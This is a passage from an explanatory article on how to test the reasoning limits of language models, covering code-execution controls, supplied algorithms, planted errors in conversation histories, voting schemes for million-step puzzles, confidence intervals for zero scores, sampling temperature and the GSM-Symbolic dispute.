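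"Depth" is a slightly misleading name, because a solver can evaluate the known terms in any order. The larger versions therefore need much more calculation, but not a longer chain of dependent steps. The method and the length of the answer also stay the same.

The researchers tested two leading models from 2026, Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8, with and without the ability to run code:

| Depth | Sol 5.6 without tools | Sol 5.6 with code | Opus 4.8 without tools | Opus 4.8 with code |
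|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Another four of Sol's requests with code at a depth of 255 failed because the server was overloaded. Even with those four counted as wrong, Sol scored 88%.

These differences are far too large to be due to chance, but they don't explain why code helped. Writing a program might lead a model to a better method, or the extra turns might give it more chances to correct itself. Koplow and colleagues tested these explanations on two smaller Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters.

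They first let each model solve a task at a depth of 31 by running code. They then left the exchange in view, including the successful program and its output, but told the model it could no longer run code. The model received new examples for the next term and could revise its first answer up to three times. Neither model did better than guessing in 500 trials each. The smaller model's accuracy went from 0.2% on the first answer to 0% after the revisions, and the larger model's stayed at 0.4%.

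This control places the limit in execution because the model lacked only a computer to do the calculation. The model had a correct method written out in full and several chances to revise its answer, so the gain from tools can't have come just from knowing the method, writing it as code or having extra turns.

Longer responses are also an unlikely explanation. At this depth, the models used on average at most about 35% more tokens with tools than without, and the larger model often used fewer with tools.

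The control covers only two small models at one depth, and the models received no feedback that could have guided their revisions. It also doesn't separate slips in a long calculation from guesses. Evaluating about 500 terms by hand is tedious, so a model might not attempt it. The same is true of the larger models at greater depths. All of their requests without tools returned an answer, but they may not have done the whole calculation. Reading their reasoning, where the developer makes it available, could help to tell slips from guesses.

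At a depth of 127, the larger Qwen model often needed to run code only once, while the smaller one needed several rounds of running and repairing its program. So the smaller model had trouble writing the method down correctly as well as carrying it out.

### Checking that the model used the tool

A model may have a tool and not use it. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, a 2026 paper, reports that Qwen3 reasoning models almost never ran Python in 400 attempts at hard mathematics problems, although they could. Their scores also fell sharply when the prompt offered tools. The lower scores aren't evidence that running code doesn't help with such problems, because the models had hardly tried it.

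A model may also call a tool and ignore the result. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) examined six models that could use tools to inspect images, on five benchmarks. Average scores rose, but most of the gain came from a minority of attempts, and in many others the model made no real use of what the tool returned. Researchers should therefore save every call and its result. They can also replace a result with a false one to see whether the answer changes.

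The kind of tool matters as well, because some tools do no reasoning. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) studied state space models, which compress the text they have read into a fixed-size memory. In one experiment, the models could use a search command that listed every place a piece of text occurred. They learned to work through logic problems with 1,000 connected parts, more than they had seen in training. Because the command only looked up text, their success is better evidence of their own reasoning than it would be if they had used a program that solves the whole problem.

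### Separating counting from analogy

A dispute about letter puzzles shows how a tool can take over one part of a task and leave the model to do the part researchers want to test. In one such puzzle, "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m". In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average student on most kinds of these puzzles, and concluded that it had developed an ability to reason by analogy.

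Other researchers suspected that GPT-3 had seen similar puzzles in training. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, changed the order of the alphabet to make the puzzles less familiar. Lewis and Mitchell also reordered the alphabet, moving between two and 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols. They included the new alphabet in the prompt. One version swaps "b" and "u", so the alphabet begins "a u c d".

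Researchers gave 263 people 14 puzzles each and tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same kinds of puzzles. On the simple puzzles, people remained accurate when the alphabet changed, but the models did much worse. On the more complex ones, both people and models did badly, even with the normal alphabet. The models could usually name the letter before or after a given one, so they seemed to understand the altered alphabets.

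Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the altered puzzles also test counting. A solver has to convert letters into positions in an unfamiliar list, and language models of the time counted badly. To separate counting from analogy, they let GPT-4 run code. People clearly outperformed GPT-4 when it couldn't run code, but with code it did about as well as they did, with no significant difference (p = 0.496).

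The prompt didn't tell GPT-4 to use code, and the model used it only to find the positions of letters. GPT-4 still had to work out the rule that turned the first string into the second, whereas a program that searches for a River Crossing solution does the reasoning the puzzle was meant to test. GPT-4's results with code are therefore good evidence against the claim that it could not reason by analogy on these puzzles. But people solved them without writing code, as Webb and colleagues acknowledge, so the difference that Lewis and Mitchell found in unaided performance remains.

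The counting explanation is less secure. In the version without code, the researchers told GPT-4 to give only the answer, but in the version with code, it could reason at length and usually did. They also used different randomness settings for the two versions, and when GPT-4 with code declined to answer, they asked again until it answered. Any of these differences could have raised the score with code.

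Lewis and Mitchell's finding that models could usually name the next letter also doesn't fit well with the counting explanation, at least for puzzles that move only one place along the alphabet. A model doesn't need to count to find the next item in a printed list, although this may be harder inside a larger puzzle when it can't write down any steps. The missing control is a test of GPT-4 with room to reason but no code. If GPT-4 did as well as people then, the lack of room to reason would explain the earlier failure, and the code would have been unnecessary.

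## Supplying the algorithm to separate planning from execution

When a model solves a puzzle by running code, the model plans and a computer executes the plan. Researchers can also do the reverse by putting a complete method in the prompt, so that the model only has to carry it out. If the model then succeeds at puzzle sizes where it used to fail, it probably lacked a plan. If it fails as before, the problem should be in execution.

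The second conclusion needs more care than the first, because a model can also fail if the supplied algorithm leaves some of the planning undone or if the model never used it.

### Apple's test

Shojaee and colleagues added the solution algorithm to their prompts for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, written as pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-ordinary language). They expected this to help, since finding a solution should take far more computation than following one. But on both puzzles, accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before.

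Critics objected that models had already memorized the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi, so supplying it gave them no new information. Shojaee and colleagues replied with results from Checker Jumping, a puzzle that models seem to be less familiar with. If the critics were right, supplying the algorithm should have clearly helped there. It didn't, and the researchers concluded that reasoning models have a general difficulty carrying out logical steps.

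Whether this reply works depends on what the pseudocode told the models. The paper's appendix prints both versions.

The algorithm for Tower of Hanoi is the textbook method, and the critics are probably right that supplying it added little. In Song and colleagues' experiment, models that could not list the moves for nine disks wrote a correct program to generate them every time. Apple's test with the algorithm was therefore almost the same as its test without it, so the similar results are not surprising.

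The text is also awkward to follow when writing out moves by hand. The instructions for each stack contain the instructions for a smaller one, so with eight disks a solver may have to keep track of up to eight unfinished jobs. The pseudocode also includes a step before each move to look up the top disk on the peg, although in this method that disk is always the largest in the current stack.

The Checker Jumping version is a search procedure, not a plan. It goes through the board from left to right, tries every slide and jump, and backs up when it gets stuck. It never defines the "TryMove" function it relies on, and nothing in the printed loop makes it stop when an attempt succeeds. A programmer could fill these gaps and let a computer do the search, but a model that works in writing has to find the solution by trial and error, which is the planning that the control was supposed to remove.

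Even with two checkers of each color, a solver that tries moves in the printed order has to take back six moves before it finds the eight-move solution, and larger puzzles have more dead ends. The models therefore had to find a plan themselves, so their unchanged collapse on Checker Jumping doesn't show that they fail to carry out a known one.

Both prompts end with "You can use this algorithm as a scratchpad", which allows the model to use the algorithm but doesn't require it. Shojaee and colleagues call the steps "prescribed", but they don't report checking whether the models followed them.

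The all-or-nothing score may also have hidden an improvement. If supplying the algorithm had doubled the number of correct moves before the first error on eight disks, from 40 to 80, accuracy would still have been zero. Comparing the position of the first error with and without the algorithm would have been a more sensitive test.

### What a fair version needs

A fair version needs a direct rule, which gives the next move from the current position without any searching. Tower of Hanoi has a well-known one:

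1. Move the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction. With an even number of disks, it goes from peg 0 to 1 to 2 and back to 0. With an odd number, it goes the other way.
2. Make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk.
3. Repeat both steps until the whole stack is on the last peg.

The solver only needs to know where the disks are and whether the last move involved the smallest one.

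Pushkin and Abbé give a direct rule for Checker Jumping in their prompts. Call a checker "home" if it belongs to an unbroken row of its own color at the end of the board it is heading for. Red moves right and blue moves left. The solver rejects any move that would leave:

- two red checkers directly to the right of the empty square, unless they are home;
- two blue checkers directly to the left of the empty square, unless they are home;
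- a blue checker directly to the left of the empty square and a red one directly to the right, unless at least one of them is home.

Any other legal move is safe. This is how the rule works with two checkers of each color, where a hyphen marks the empty square:

| Board | Possible next boards | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| RR-BB | R-RBB or RRB-B | neither |
| R-RBB | -RRBB or RBR-B | -RRBB |
| RBR-B | RB-RB or RBRB- | RB-RB |
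| RBRB- | RB-BR | none |
| RB-BR | -BRBR or RBB-R | RBB-R |

From -BRBR, the last three moves are forced. The rule avoids every dead end where the trial-and-error search loses time, and a solver never has to look more than one move ahead.

The prompt must then tell the model to follow the rule, and researchers must check that it did. Pushkin and Abbé ask the model for the full board after every move, so a program can distinguish a badly chosen move from a good move recorded wrongly.

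Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) used a simpler check in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*. They gave 15 models arithmetic procedures in which each step combines two earlier results, and told them to carry out every step exactly as written. On average, 63% of first answers were correct with five steps, and 20% with 95. The researchers also counted the numbered steps in the models' visible reasoning, and found that failed attempts often had fewer steps than the procedure. Some of these models had stopped following the procedure, which a final score alone would not show. This count is only a minimum check, because a model can number a step and still get it wrong.

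Apple's conclusion about execution is probably right for Tower of Hanoi, mainly because the same kinds of models can write a program that solves the puzzle. For Checker Jumping, the test doesn't settle whether execution is the problem. Shojaee and colleagues report no such test for River Crossing, where the early failures look least like execution errors.

### Running sums from a given plan

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that tests execution and leaves the model almost nothing to plan. The prompt supplies the knowledge in a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn (one message and one reply), the model receives the plan as one or more words whose numbers it has to add to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after these two words is 57.

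In the first experiment, models received one word per turn and had to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having every total correct so far fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a steady accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken about 69 turns to fall that low.

Models had difficulty looking up numbers and adding them while keeping a running total, though they were nearly perfect at each operation on its own. They did somewhat worse when they had to add given numbers to a running total, and worse still when they also had to look the numbers up.

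Models can fail at a different point on other tasks. *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025) had models follow a table of rules that gave the next state for each combination of state and action. Many failures occurred because models couldn't find the right rule when there were many possible actions. Fewer occurred because they had many states to remember. Execution therefore involves several abilities.

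Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could handle in a single turn while still getting the total right at least 80% of the time:

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, without written reasoning | fewer than 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | over 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |

These figures are based on a higher success rate than the 50% normally used for horizon length. With a constant error rate, the figures at 50% would be about three times as high.

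These models came out within a year of one another, yet the best managed more than 500 times as many steps as the worst. A failure at 100 steps may therefore reveal more about the model tested than about language models in general. Liao (2026) argues in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* that reliability must decay exponentially along any single long chain of steps, but Liao assumes this decay instead of deriving it.

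Adding up a list is an easy kind of long task, because the order doesn't matter and a model could in theory add many numbers at once. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test by having models multiply small matrices, where the order does matter. The results were similar. Models could not multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, and they did much better with it.

They argue that the models Apple tested also failed at executing the plan, because they followed the correct one for many moves before going wrong. This fits Tower of Hanoi but not River Crossing, where the answers broke a rule after about four crossings.

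### Planted errors in the history

The models in the one-word test became less accurate with each turn, and there were two possible causes. One is that the conversation gets longer, and models may handle long texts less well. The other is that the conversation fills up with the model's own mistakes. Language models learn to continue a text in a likely way, and a likely continuation of a text full of errors may be another error. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning.

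In an ordinary run, length and mistakes grow together, so nobody can tell their effects apart. The researchers separated them by replacing the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format and choosing what share were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100.

If all the earlier replies are correct, any drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 must come from length. Any further drop as the share of planted errors rises, with the length fixed at 100 turns, must come from the errors. The grader checked only whether the model added the latest number correctly to the previous total, so the model lost no credit for starting from a wrong total in the planted history.

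Both effects appeared. Larger models handled length better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But they still became less accurate as the share of planted errors rose.

This scoring could unfairly penalize a model that corrected an earlier mistake, since the grader would presumably mark the true total wrong. That is unlikely to explain the result, because without written reasoning even the largest models could not reliably add more than about six numbers at once.

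*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) separates the effect of errors from the effect of length in another way. When small programming models were shown their own failed program, their success rate dropped by 6.1 percentage points. A similar amount of correct code from other tasks did no harm, so the extra length did not cause the drop. But only the failed program was about the task at hand, and a wrong attempt at the same problem may be more distracting than anything about a different one.

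Written reasoning seemed to remove self-conditioning. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate in turn 100 when all the earlier answers in their history were wrong as when they were all correct. Sinha and colleagues noticed that these models did not refer to their earlier answers when they reasoned.

That protection has limits. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to the problem they were about to solve, and told them to check these first. On 13 problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, one wrong solution lowered the accuracy of the small model GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 19%, but lowered GPT-5's only from 88% to 82%. In further tests on open models, accuracy still fell when the prompt stated that the solution was wrong. A model can ignore old totals in a running sum and start again,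 but a plausible wrong approach to the same problem may be harder to ignore.

Apple's grading method limits how much of its results self-conditioning can explain. The grader failed a list of moves at its first illegal move, which earlier illegal moves in the list can't have caused. A failed attempt in the models' reasoning could still have influenced the final answer, because the prompt told the models to write out a complete list whenever they explored a solution. Nobody has tested this on Apple's puzzles.

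Removing the errors from the history doesn't always fix the problem either. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that experiments with planted histories had no environment outside the text. In a running sum, for example, the last written total is the only state. But if a model has moved a disk to the wrong peg in an external environment, the disk stays there even after the move is deleted from the history.

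### A million moves without an error

If a long history makes mistakes more likely, one remedy is to give the model no history. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues built a system that solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't write out long reasoning.

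The system starts a new request for each move. The prompt contains the puzzle's rules, the direct rule, the current position and the previous move. The model must write the next move and the resulting position, which the system copies into the next prompt.

It also asks for every move at least three times, and keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of any other. Suppose that a model is right with probability p, and that all its wrong answers agree, which is the worst case. The right answer then gets k votes ahead first with probability

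1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

With an error rate of one in 1,000, a model that answers only once per move has practically no chance of completing a million moves. If it instead answers each move repeatedly until one answer leads by two votes, the chance rises to about 35%. Requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the right answer is the most likely one at every step.

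Finally, the system throws out replies that are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again. Long replies were much less reliable, and replies with formatting errors often contained confused reasoning. The program that reads the replies also rejects any position in which one of the 20 disks is missing or appears twice, so it catches some mistakes unrelated to format.

The success therefore belongs to the whole system. People chose the rule and divided the task into single moves, and ordinary software stored the position, counted the votes and discarded suspicious replies. The model read a position, applied the rule and wrote the result. The result doesn't show that GPT-4.1 mini could write a million, or even a thousand, correct moves in one response.

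In Apple's test, the error rate per move was roughly 10 to 20 times higher with eight disks than with five. When Meyerson and colleagues tested several models one move at a time, the error rate stayed about the same as they added disks. The collapse evidently happens because it gets harder to keep track of the position and the plan over a long answer, not because the individual moves get harder in larger puzzles.

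Short answers alone are not enough. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also asked for a few moves at a time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed from about eight disks. Their model had to work out from the position which part of the plan came next, whereas the direct rule and the previous move determine this. That difference probably explains the failure, but the two experiments also differ in other ways, including the voting.

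Newer models also need less help. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5-mini on its own solved 73% of a set of Tower of Hanoi problems of increasing size.

One of the million moves needed 18 votes, far more than any other. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top. In the wrong replies that the paper reproduces, the model mistook the first disk on one peg's list for the top disk and so moved disk 13 onto disk 14. The top disk on that peg was actually disk 2. Two of these replies made the same wrong move but described the resulting position differently, so the system counted them as different answers, which split the votes for that move. The right answer eventually won, but the error was clearly systematic.

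### Steps that a model keeps getting wrong

Pushkin and Abbé found many more such steps in Checker Jumping. They gave the models a direct rule for each puzzle, asked for one move at a time from a correct position, and repeated each step 25 or 50 times to see where errors occurred.

In Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was never above 8% on any move. In Checker Jumping, it got a few moves wrong more than half the time once there were 12 checkers of each color. GPT-5.2 also got some moves wrong that often with 15 checkers of each color. Checker Jumping at that size takes 255 moves, the same as Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, so the number of moves can't explain the difference between the two puzzles.

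Voting lowers accuracy on a hard step if the model usually gives the same wrong answer. For example, if a model is right on 40% of single tries and its wrong answers all agree, the right answer wins a vote with a required lead of three only 23% of the time. Requiring a larger lead, which takes more tries, lowers this further.

Pushkin and Abbé's alternative starts by asking for the next move several times. If all the replies agree, the system accepts the move. Otherwise it asks the model to write out eight moves in a row, starting both from the current position and from the one before it. It discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, and takes a vote on the disputed move. The table gives the share of puzzles solved:

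| Checkers of each color | Moves | o4-mini, voting | o4-mini, looking ahead | GPT-5.2, voting | GPT-5.2, looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% | – | – |
| 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% | – | – |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | – | – | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | – | – | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | – | – | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | – | – | 0% | 80% |

With voting alone, GPT-5.2 solved nearly every puzzle with 14 or 16 checkers and none with 15 or 17. Random errors that accumulate over a longer solution could not produce this pattern. A researcher would have missed the failure by testing only 14 and 16 checkers, and might have reported a collapse after testing only 15 and 17.

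Looking ahead doesn't help in every case. With 14 checkers, Qwen3-235B solved 84% of puzzles by looking ahead and 100% with voting. Looking ahead also uses many more tokens. With 13 checkers, o4-mini used about seven million tokens per puzzle, compared with about 460,000 when it answered each step once.

Much of the benefit seems to come from changing the starting point. With 15 checkers, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right half the time when it started at that step, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier and worked forward, and every time when it started two moves earlier. With 13 checkers, o4-mini's success fell from 76% to zero when Pushkin and Abbé stopped combining answers from different starting points, and to 28% when they instead removed the extra moves ahead.

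The hard steps also varied much more between models than between repeated samples from one model. A step that is hard for o4-mini may be easy for GPT-5.2, so the difficulty isn't inherent to the puzzle.

### Why "only execution" can mislead

Sinha and colleagues warn against mistaking failures of execution for an inability to reason. Their running sums support this warning, since a model that loses track of a total may still be good at working out what to add. But GPT-5.2's failures with 15 checkers were systematic, so someone who relied on it for that task would get a wrong result every time, however many votes they collected. Calling such failures "only execution" is misleading because it suggests random slips that another try would fix.

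To tell these two kinds of failure apart, researchers need to sample each step many times from a correct position and record how often it fails and whether the wrong answers agree. More votes can correct low error rates spread evenly over the steps, but if a few steps fail more than half the time, researchers need to explain why.

Pushkin and Abbé found that o4-mini's errors in Tower of Hanoi mostly came from choosing the wrong move, while in Checker Jumping it usually chose a good move and then wrote down the new board incorrectly. A likely cause is that language models are known to have trouble copying long runs of identical symbols. With 13 checkers of each color, the Checker Jumping board is a row of 27 symbols with long stretches of the same letter. On its hardest steps, o4-mini tended to leave out one red checker from such a stretch, and GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. Tower of Hanoi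 avoids this problem because each disk has its own number.

This can't explain Apple's Checker Jumping results, because the models there failed with only four checkers of each color and did not have to write out the board in their answers. But it does mean the hard steps may be partly an artifact of the notation. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers or the squares, which they have not yet tried. If the hard steps then disappeared, the models' real weakness would be copying rows of identical letters. If they remained, the models would be failing because of something in the puzzle itself, even when given the rule.

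## Repeating the test with other prompts, samples and settings

A language model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, and a small change to the prompt can change its score. Before treating a failure as a limit, researchers need to know whether it would happen again. Each kind of repetition checks only one thing, so sending the same prompt 1,000 times doesn't show how the model would do with a different prompt.

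| Source of variation | How to repeat the test | What the repetition measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Send the same prompt again | How often the model solves this item with this prompt |
| Wording | Rephrase the instructions without changing their meaning | Whether the result depends on one phrasing |
| Order of options | Shuffle the answers to a multiple-choice question | Whether the model favors a position, such as the first answer |
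| Worked examples | Change how many solved examples the prompt contains, and how it presents them | Whether the model needs examples or stumbles over them |
| Choice of items | Use new items of the same kind and difficulty | Whether the result holds for the kind of problem or only for one instance |
| Settings | Change the randomness or the output budget | Whether the result depends on how the researchers ran the model |
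| Model version | Give the same items to other models | Whether the limit is specific to one model |

Psychologists distinguish test-retest reliability, the agreement between repeated runs of one test, from parallel-forms reliability, the agreement between different versions of a test. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues measured both in four leading models in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026). The models chose between a sure amount of a game currency and a gamble with an even chance of winning 20 units or nothing. The researchers used these choices to estimate the sure amount each model valued as highly as the gamble.

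For Claude Opus 5, this amount had a standard deviation of about 0.3 units when the prompt stayed the same, but it shifted by about 1.5 units depending on whether the prompt presented all 11 choices together or one at a time. Rerunning a single prompt would have missed most of this variation. The other three models hardly varied between reruns or between formats. The paper describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but by its reported numbers Opus 5 is the least stable. These choices have no right answer, so the experiment measures consistency, not reasoning.

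A consistent answer can also be wrong. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) gives examples in which Qwen3-8B answered a mathematics problem incorrectly but very consistently across altered versions, and others in which it answered the original correctly but gave widely varying answers to the altered versions.

### What zero successes can show

A score of zero in 25 attempts doesn't mean that the model never succeeds. If its true success rate is q and the attempts are independent, the probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − q)^n. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper limit is the rate at which n failures in a row would have a probability of 2.5%:

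q = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

If a model fails every attempt, its highest plausible success rate is 13.7% for 25 attempts and 30.8% for ten. The same calculation in reverse gives the lowest plausible rate when every attempt succeeds.

| Attempts | If none succeeds, the true rate could be as high as | If all succeed, the true rate could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 48% |
| 10 | 31% | 69% |
| 25 | 14% | 86% |
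| 100 | 4% | 96% |
| 368 | 1% | 99% |

The fall in accuracy in Apple's study is too large to be chance. If "near-perfect" with five disks means 24 correct responses out of 25, the true rate was probably between 80% and 99.9%, while zero out of 25 with eight disks means a true rate of at most about 14%. But the exact point of collapse is uncertain. A model that solves a puzzle 10% of the time has about a 7% chance of scoring zero in 25 attempts. The study covered several models, four puzzles and many sizes, so at least one score of zero could easily have come from a model that sometimes solves the puzzle at that size.

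Results at neighboring puzzle sizes help estimate a model's success rate. A model that scores zero at three sizes in a row has failed 75 times. If larger puzzles are never easier for the model, its success rate at the largest of the three sizes is at most about 5%.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran each setting ten times in their replication, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's consistent failures with about eight or more disks are compatible with a success rate of up to 31%. They also compared Gemini with Apple's models, but had to estimate those models' success rates from the printed charts. Ten runs are enough to establish only large differences. Suppose Gemini had solved a puzzle twice in ten attempts and an Apple model had never solved it in 25. If the two models were equally good, there would be about an 8% chance that both successes fell among Gemini's attempts. With three successes instead of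 two, the chance would be about 2%.

Song and colleagues used even fewer attempts, five per size. DeepSeek-R1's successes with seven disks fell from five to three when it worked through its own code, but with so few attempts, this drop is not evidence that the code made things worse.

### Many responses to one puzzle are not many puzzles

Apple's study used only one starting position for each size of a puzzle, so the 25 responses for eight disks were all attempts at the same puzzle with the same prompt.

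Suppose a model always solves half of all eight-disk arrangements and never solves the other half. Testing it 25 times on one arrangement would give a score of either 0% or 100%, with a narrow confidence interval that would be wrong for eight-disk puzzles in general. Testing it once on each of 25 random arrangements would give a score of around 50%.

In general, if researchers collect k responses to each of m randomly chosen items, the variance of the average score is

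B/m + W/(mk)

Here B is the variance of the true success rates between items, and W is the average variance between responses to the same item. More responses per item reduce only the W term. A fixed number of responses therefore gives the best estimate of average performance when spread over as many items as possible. Repeating one item is useful for finding out whether the model always fails on it.

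For Apple's puzzles, researchers could start from random legal arrangements, relabel the pegs and blocks, and write several versions of each prompt. The new arrangements would have to take about as many moves to solve as the originals, since otherwise the puzzles might be easier or harder.

Small sets of items also make rankings unreliable. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, ranked eight open models by how consistently they extracted the same list of rules and conditions from a prompt. He then repeatedly resampled his prompts at random and ranked the models again. The model in last place stayed there 99% of the time, but the top two each kept their places only 68% of the time, and the middle four between 27% and 48%.

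Sarkar also found that the provider had withdrawn four of the eight models within ten weeks, so nobody can repeat the study as he ran it. This makes it important to save the raw responses and record the date and exact model version. DeepSeek-R1 is easier to retest than most of the models in Apple's study because anyone can download it.

### Leaving out badly formatted answers

Excluding answers because of their format, as Shojaee and colleagues did, can raise or lower a model's score. Suppose a model gives 20 correct answers, 60 wrong answers and 20 that the grading program can't read. Leaving out the unreadable answers gives a score of 25%. The true score would be 20% if those answers were all confused attempts, and 40% if they were all correct solutions in an unusual layout. Readers can work out this range only if the researchers report how many answers they left out.

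Time limits can bias a score in the same way as output budgets. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) gave models 600 seconds for each puzzle and found that they ran out of time on the puzzles that were hardest for them, so the paper reports the number of missing responses in every table.

Apple's study doesn't report how many responses were left after filtering. If DeepSeek-R1's 18.2% on eight disks comes from fewer than 25 responses, it must be either two correct out of 11 or four out of 22. Two out of 11 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 52%. If the researchers had collected 25 responses and the 14 they filtered out were all failures, the unfiltered score would have been 8%.

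Another figure, 44.1% for the same model on Blocks World with four blocks, requires at least 34 responses (15 out of 34). At least some of the results therefore seem to come from more than the 25 responses the paper describes.

### Turning off the sampling

Some critics suggested that the collapse came from random sampling. At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to these probabilities. Over thousands of tokens, an occasional unlikely choice could ruin a list of moves that the model would otherwise get right.

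A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At a temperature of 1, which Apple used in its main experiments, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At 0, it always picks the most probable token. Shojaee and colleagues repeated their tests of DeepSeek-R1 at a temperature of 0:

| Puzzle | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Collapse at 8 disks | 18.2% at 8 disks, collapse at 9 |
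| Blocks World | Collapse at 4 blocks | 44.1% at 4 blocks, collapse at 30 |

DeepSeek-R1 also collapsed on the other two puzzles with sampling turned off, so unlucky random choices can't fully explain its failures. An accumulation of small errors could still contribute, because the most probable token can also be wrong. Raju and Netrapalli, for instance, attribute errors to noise in the model's attention, which turning off sampling doesn't remove.

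Shojaee and colleagues also conclude that sampling delays the collapse, but the evidence for this is weak for Tower of Hanoi. Without sampling, repeated responses to the same prompt should be nearly identical, so even 25 of them count for little more than one attempt. A model with an 18.2% success rate would fail a single attempt 82% of the time.

The Blocks World result is stranger. Turning off sampling moved the collapse from 30 blocks to four, though the paper says it stayed at "roughly the same points". This is possibly because reasoning models can get stuck repeating themselves at low temperatures. DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 for R1 to prevent endless repetition and incoherent text, and both of Apple's settings were outside that range. A third run at 0.6, with a record of how each response ended, would show whether the temperature mattered.

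Sarkar points out that even a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical responses. Researchers still need to repeat the test to find out how much the responses vary.

### Changing the names and numbers: GSM-Symbolic

Four of the six people who wrote "The Illusion of Thinking" had also worked on *GSM-Symbolic*, a paper in an earlier dispute about reasoning. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published it in October 2024 to test whether models can still solve grade-school word problems when the names and numbers change. They turned 100 questions from the GSM8K benchmark into templates and generated 50 versions of each, which made 50 new tests of 100 questions each.

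Average scores fell by 0.3 to 9.2 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's best and worst test scores commonly differed by up to 15 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models were imitating solutions they had seen in training rather than reasoning logically.

In 2025, Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov re-examined these results in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models*. They argued that much of the variation was to be expected from tests of 100 questions. For example, if a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its score has a standard deviation of four points. The best and worst of 50 such tests would differ by about 18 points on average, even if changing the names and numbers had no effect. If some questions are much harder than others, the expected gap is smaller, but a gap of 15 points is still weak evidence of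 fragile reasoning.

For any single model, most of the drops in average score were also too small to distinguish from chance, because the original score came from only 100 questions. A score of 80% on 100 questions is compatible with a true rate between about 71% and 87%. The drops across so many models are more suggestive, but the models all answered the same original questions, so their results are not independent.

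Ivanova and colleagues also noted that the new questions often contained larger numbers. In the original paper's example template, a child's toys total between 100 and 500, whereas the total in the GSM8K question was 62. A drop in performance could therefore come from harder arithmetic or from the model having seen the original questions in training. To separate these explanations, researchers could draw the new numbers from the same range as the old ones and check whether the drop remains.

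Another result holds up better. When Mirzadeh and colleagues added a sentence that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, scores fell by 17.5 to 65.7 points. In one question, someone picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis are slightly smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. These drops are far too large to be chance, but a model may subtract the kiwis because it assumes every number in a school problem matters. Telling the model that some details may be irrelevant would test that explanation.

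GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested, had the smallest drop when names and numbers were changed. It lost 0.3 points and scored 94.9% on the new questions. So even in 2024, not all language models had this weakness. GSM8K has since become easy for much smaller models, such as Qwen3-8B, which got 93% right in Verma's tests.

### Changing the wording and the examples

Prompt format strongly affected some older models. In 2024, Melanie Sclar and colleagues reported that changing details such as separators, spacing or capital letters could shift LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on the same task by up to 76 percentage points. A test that used only one format could therefore have made the model look either very capable or severely limited.

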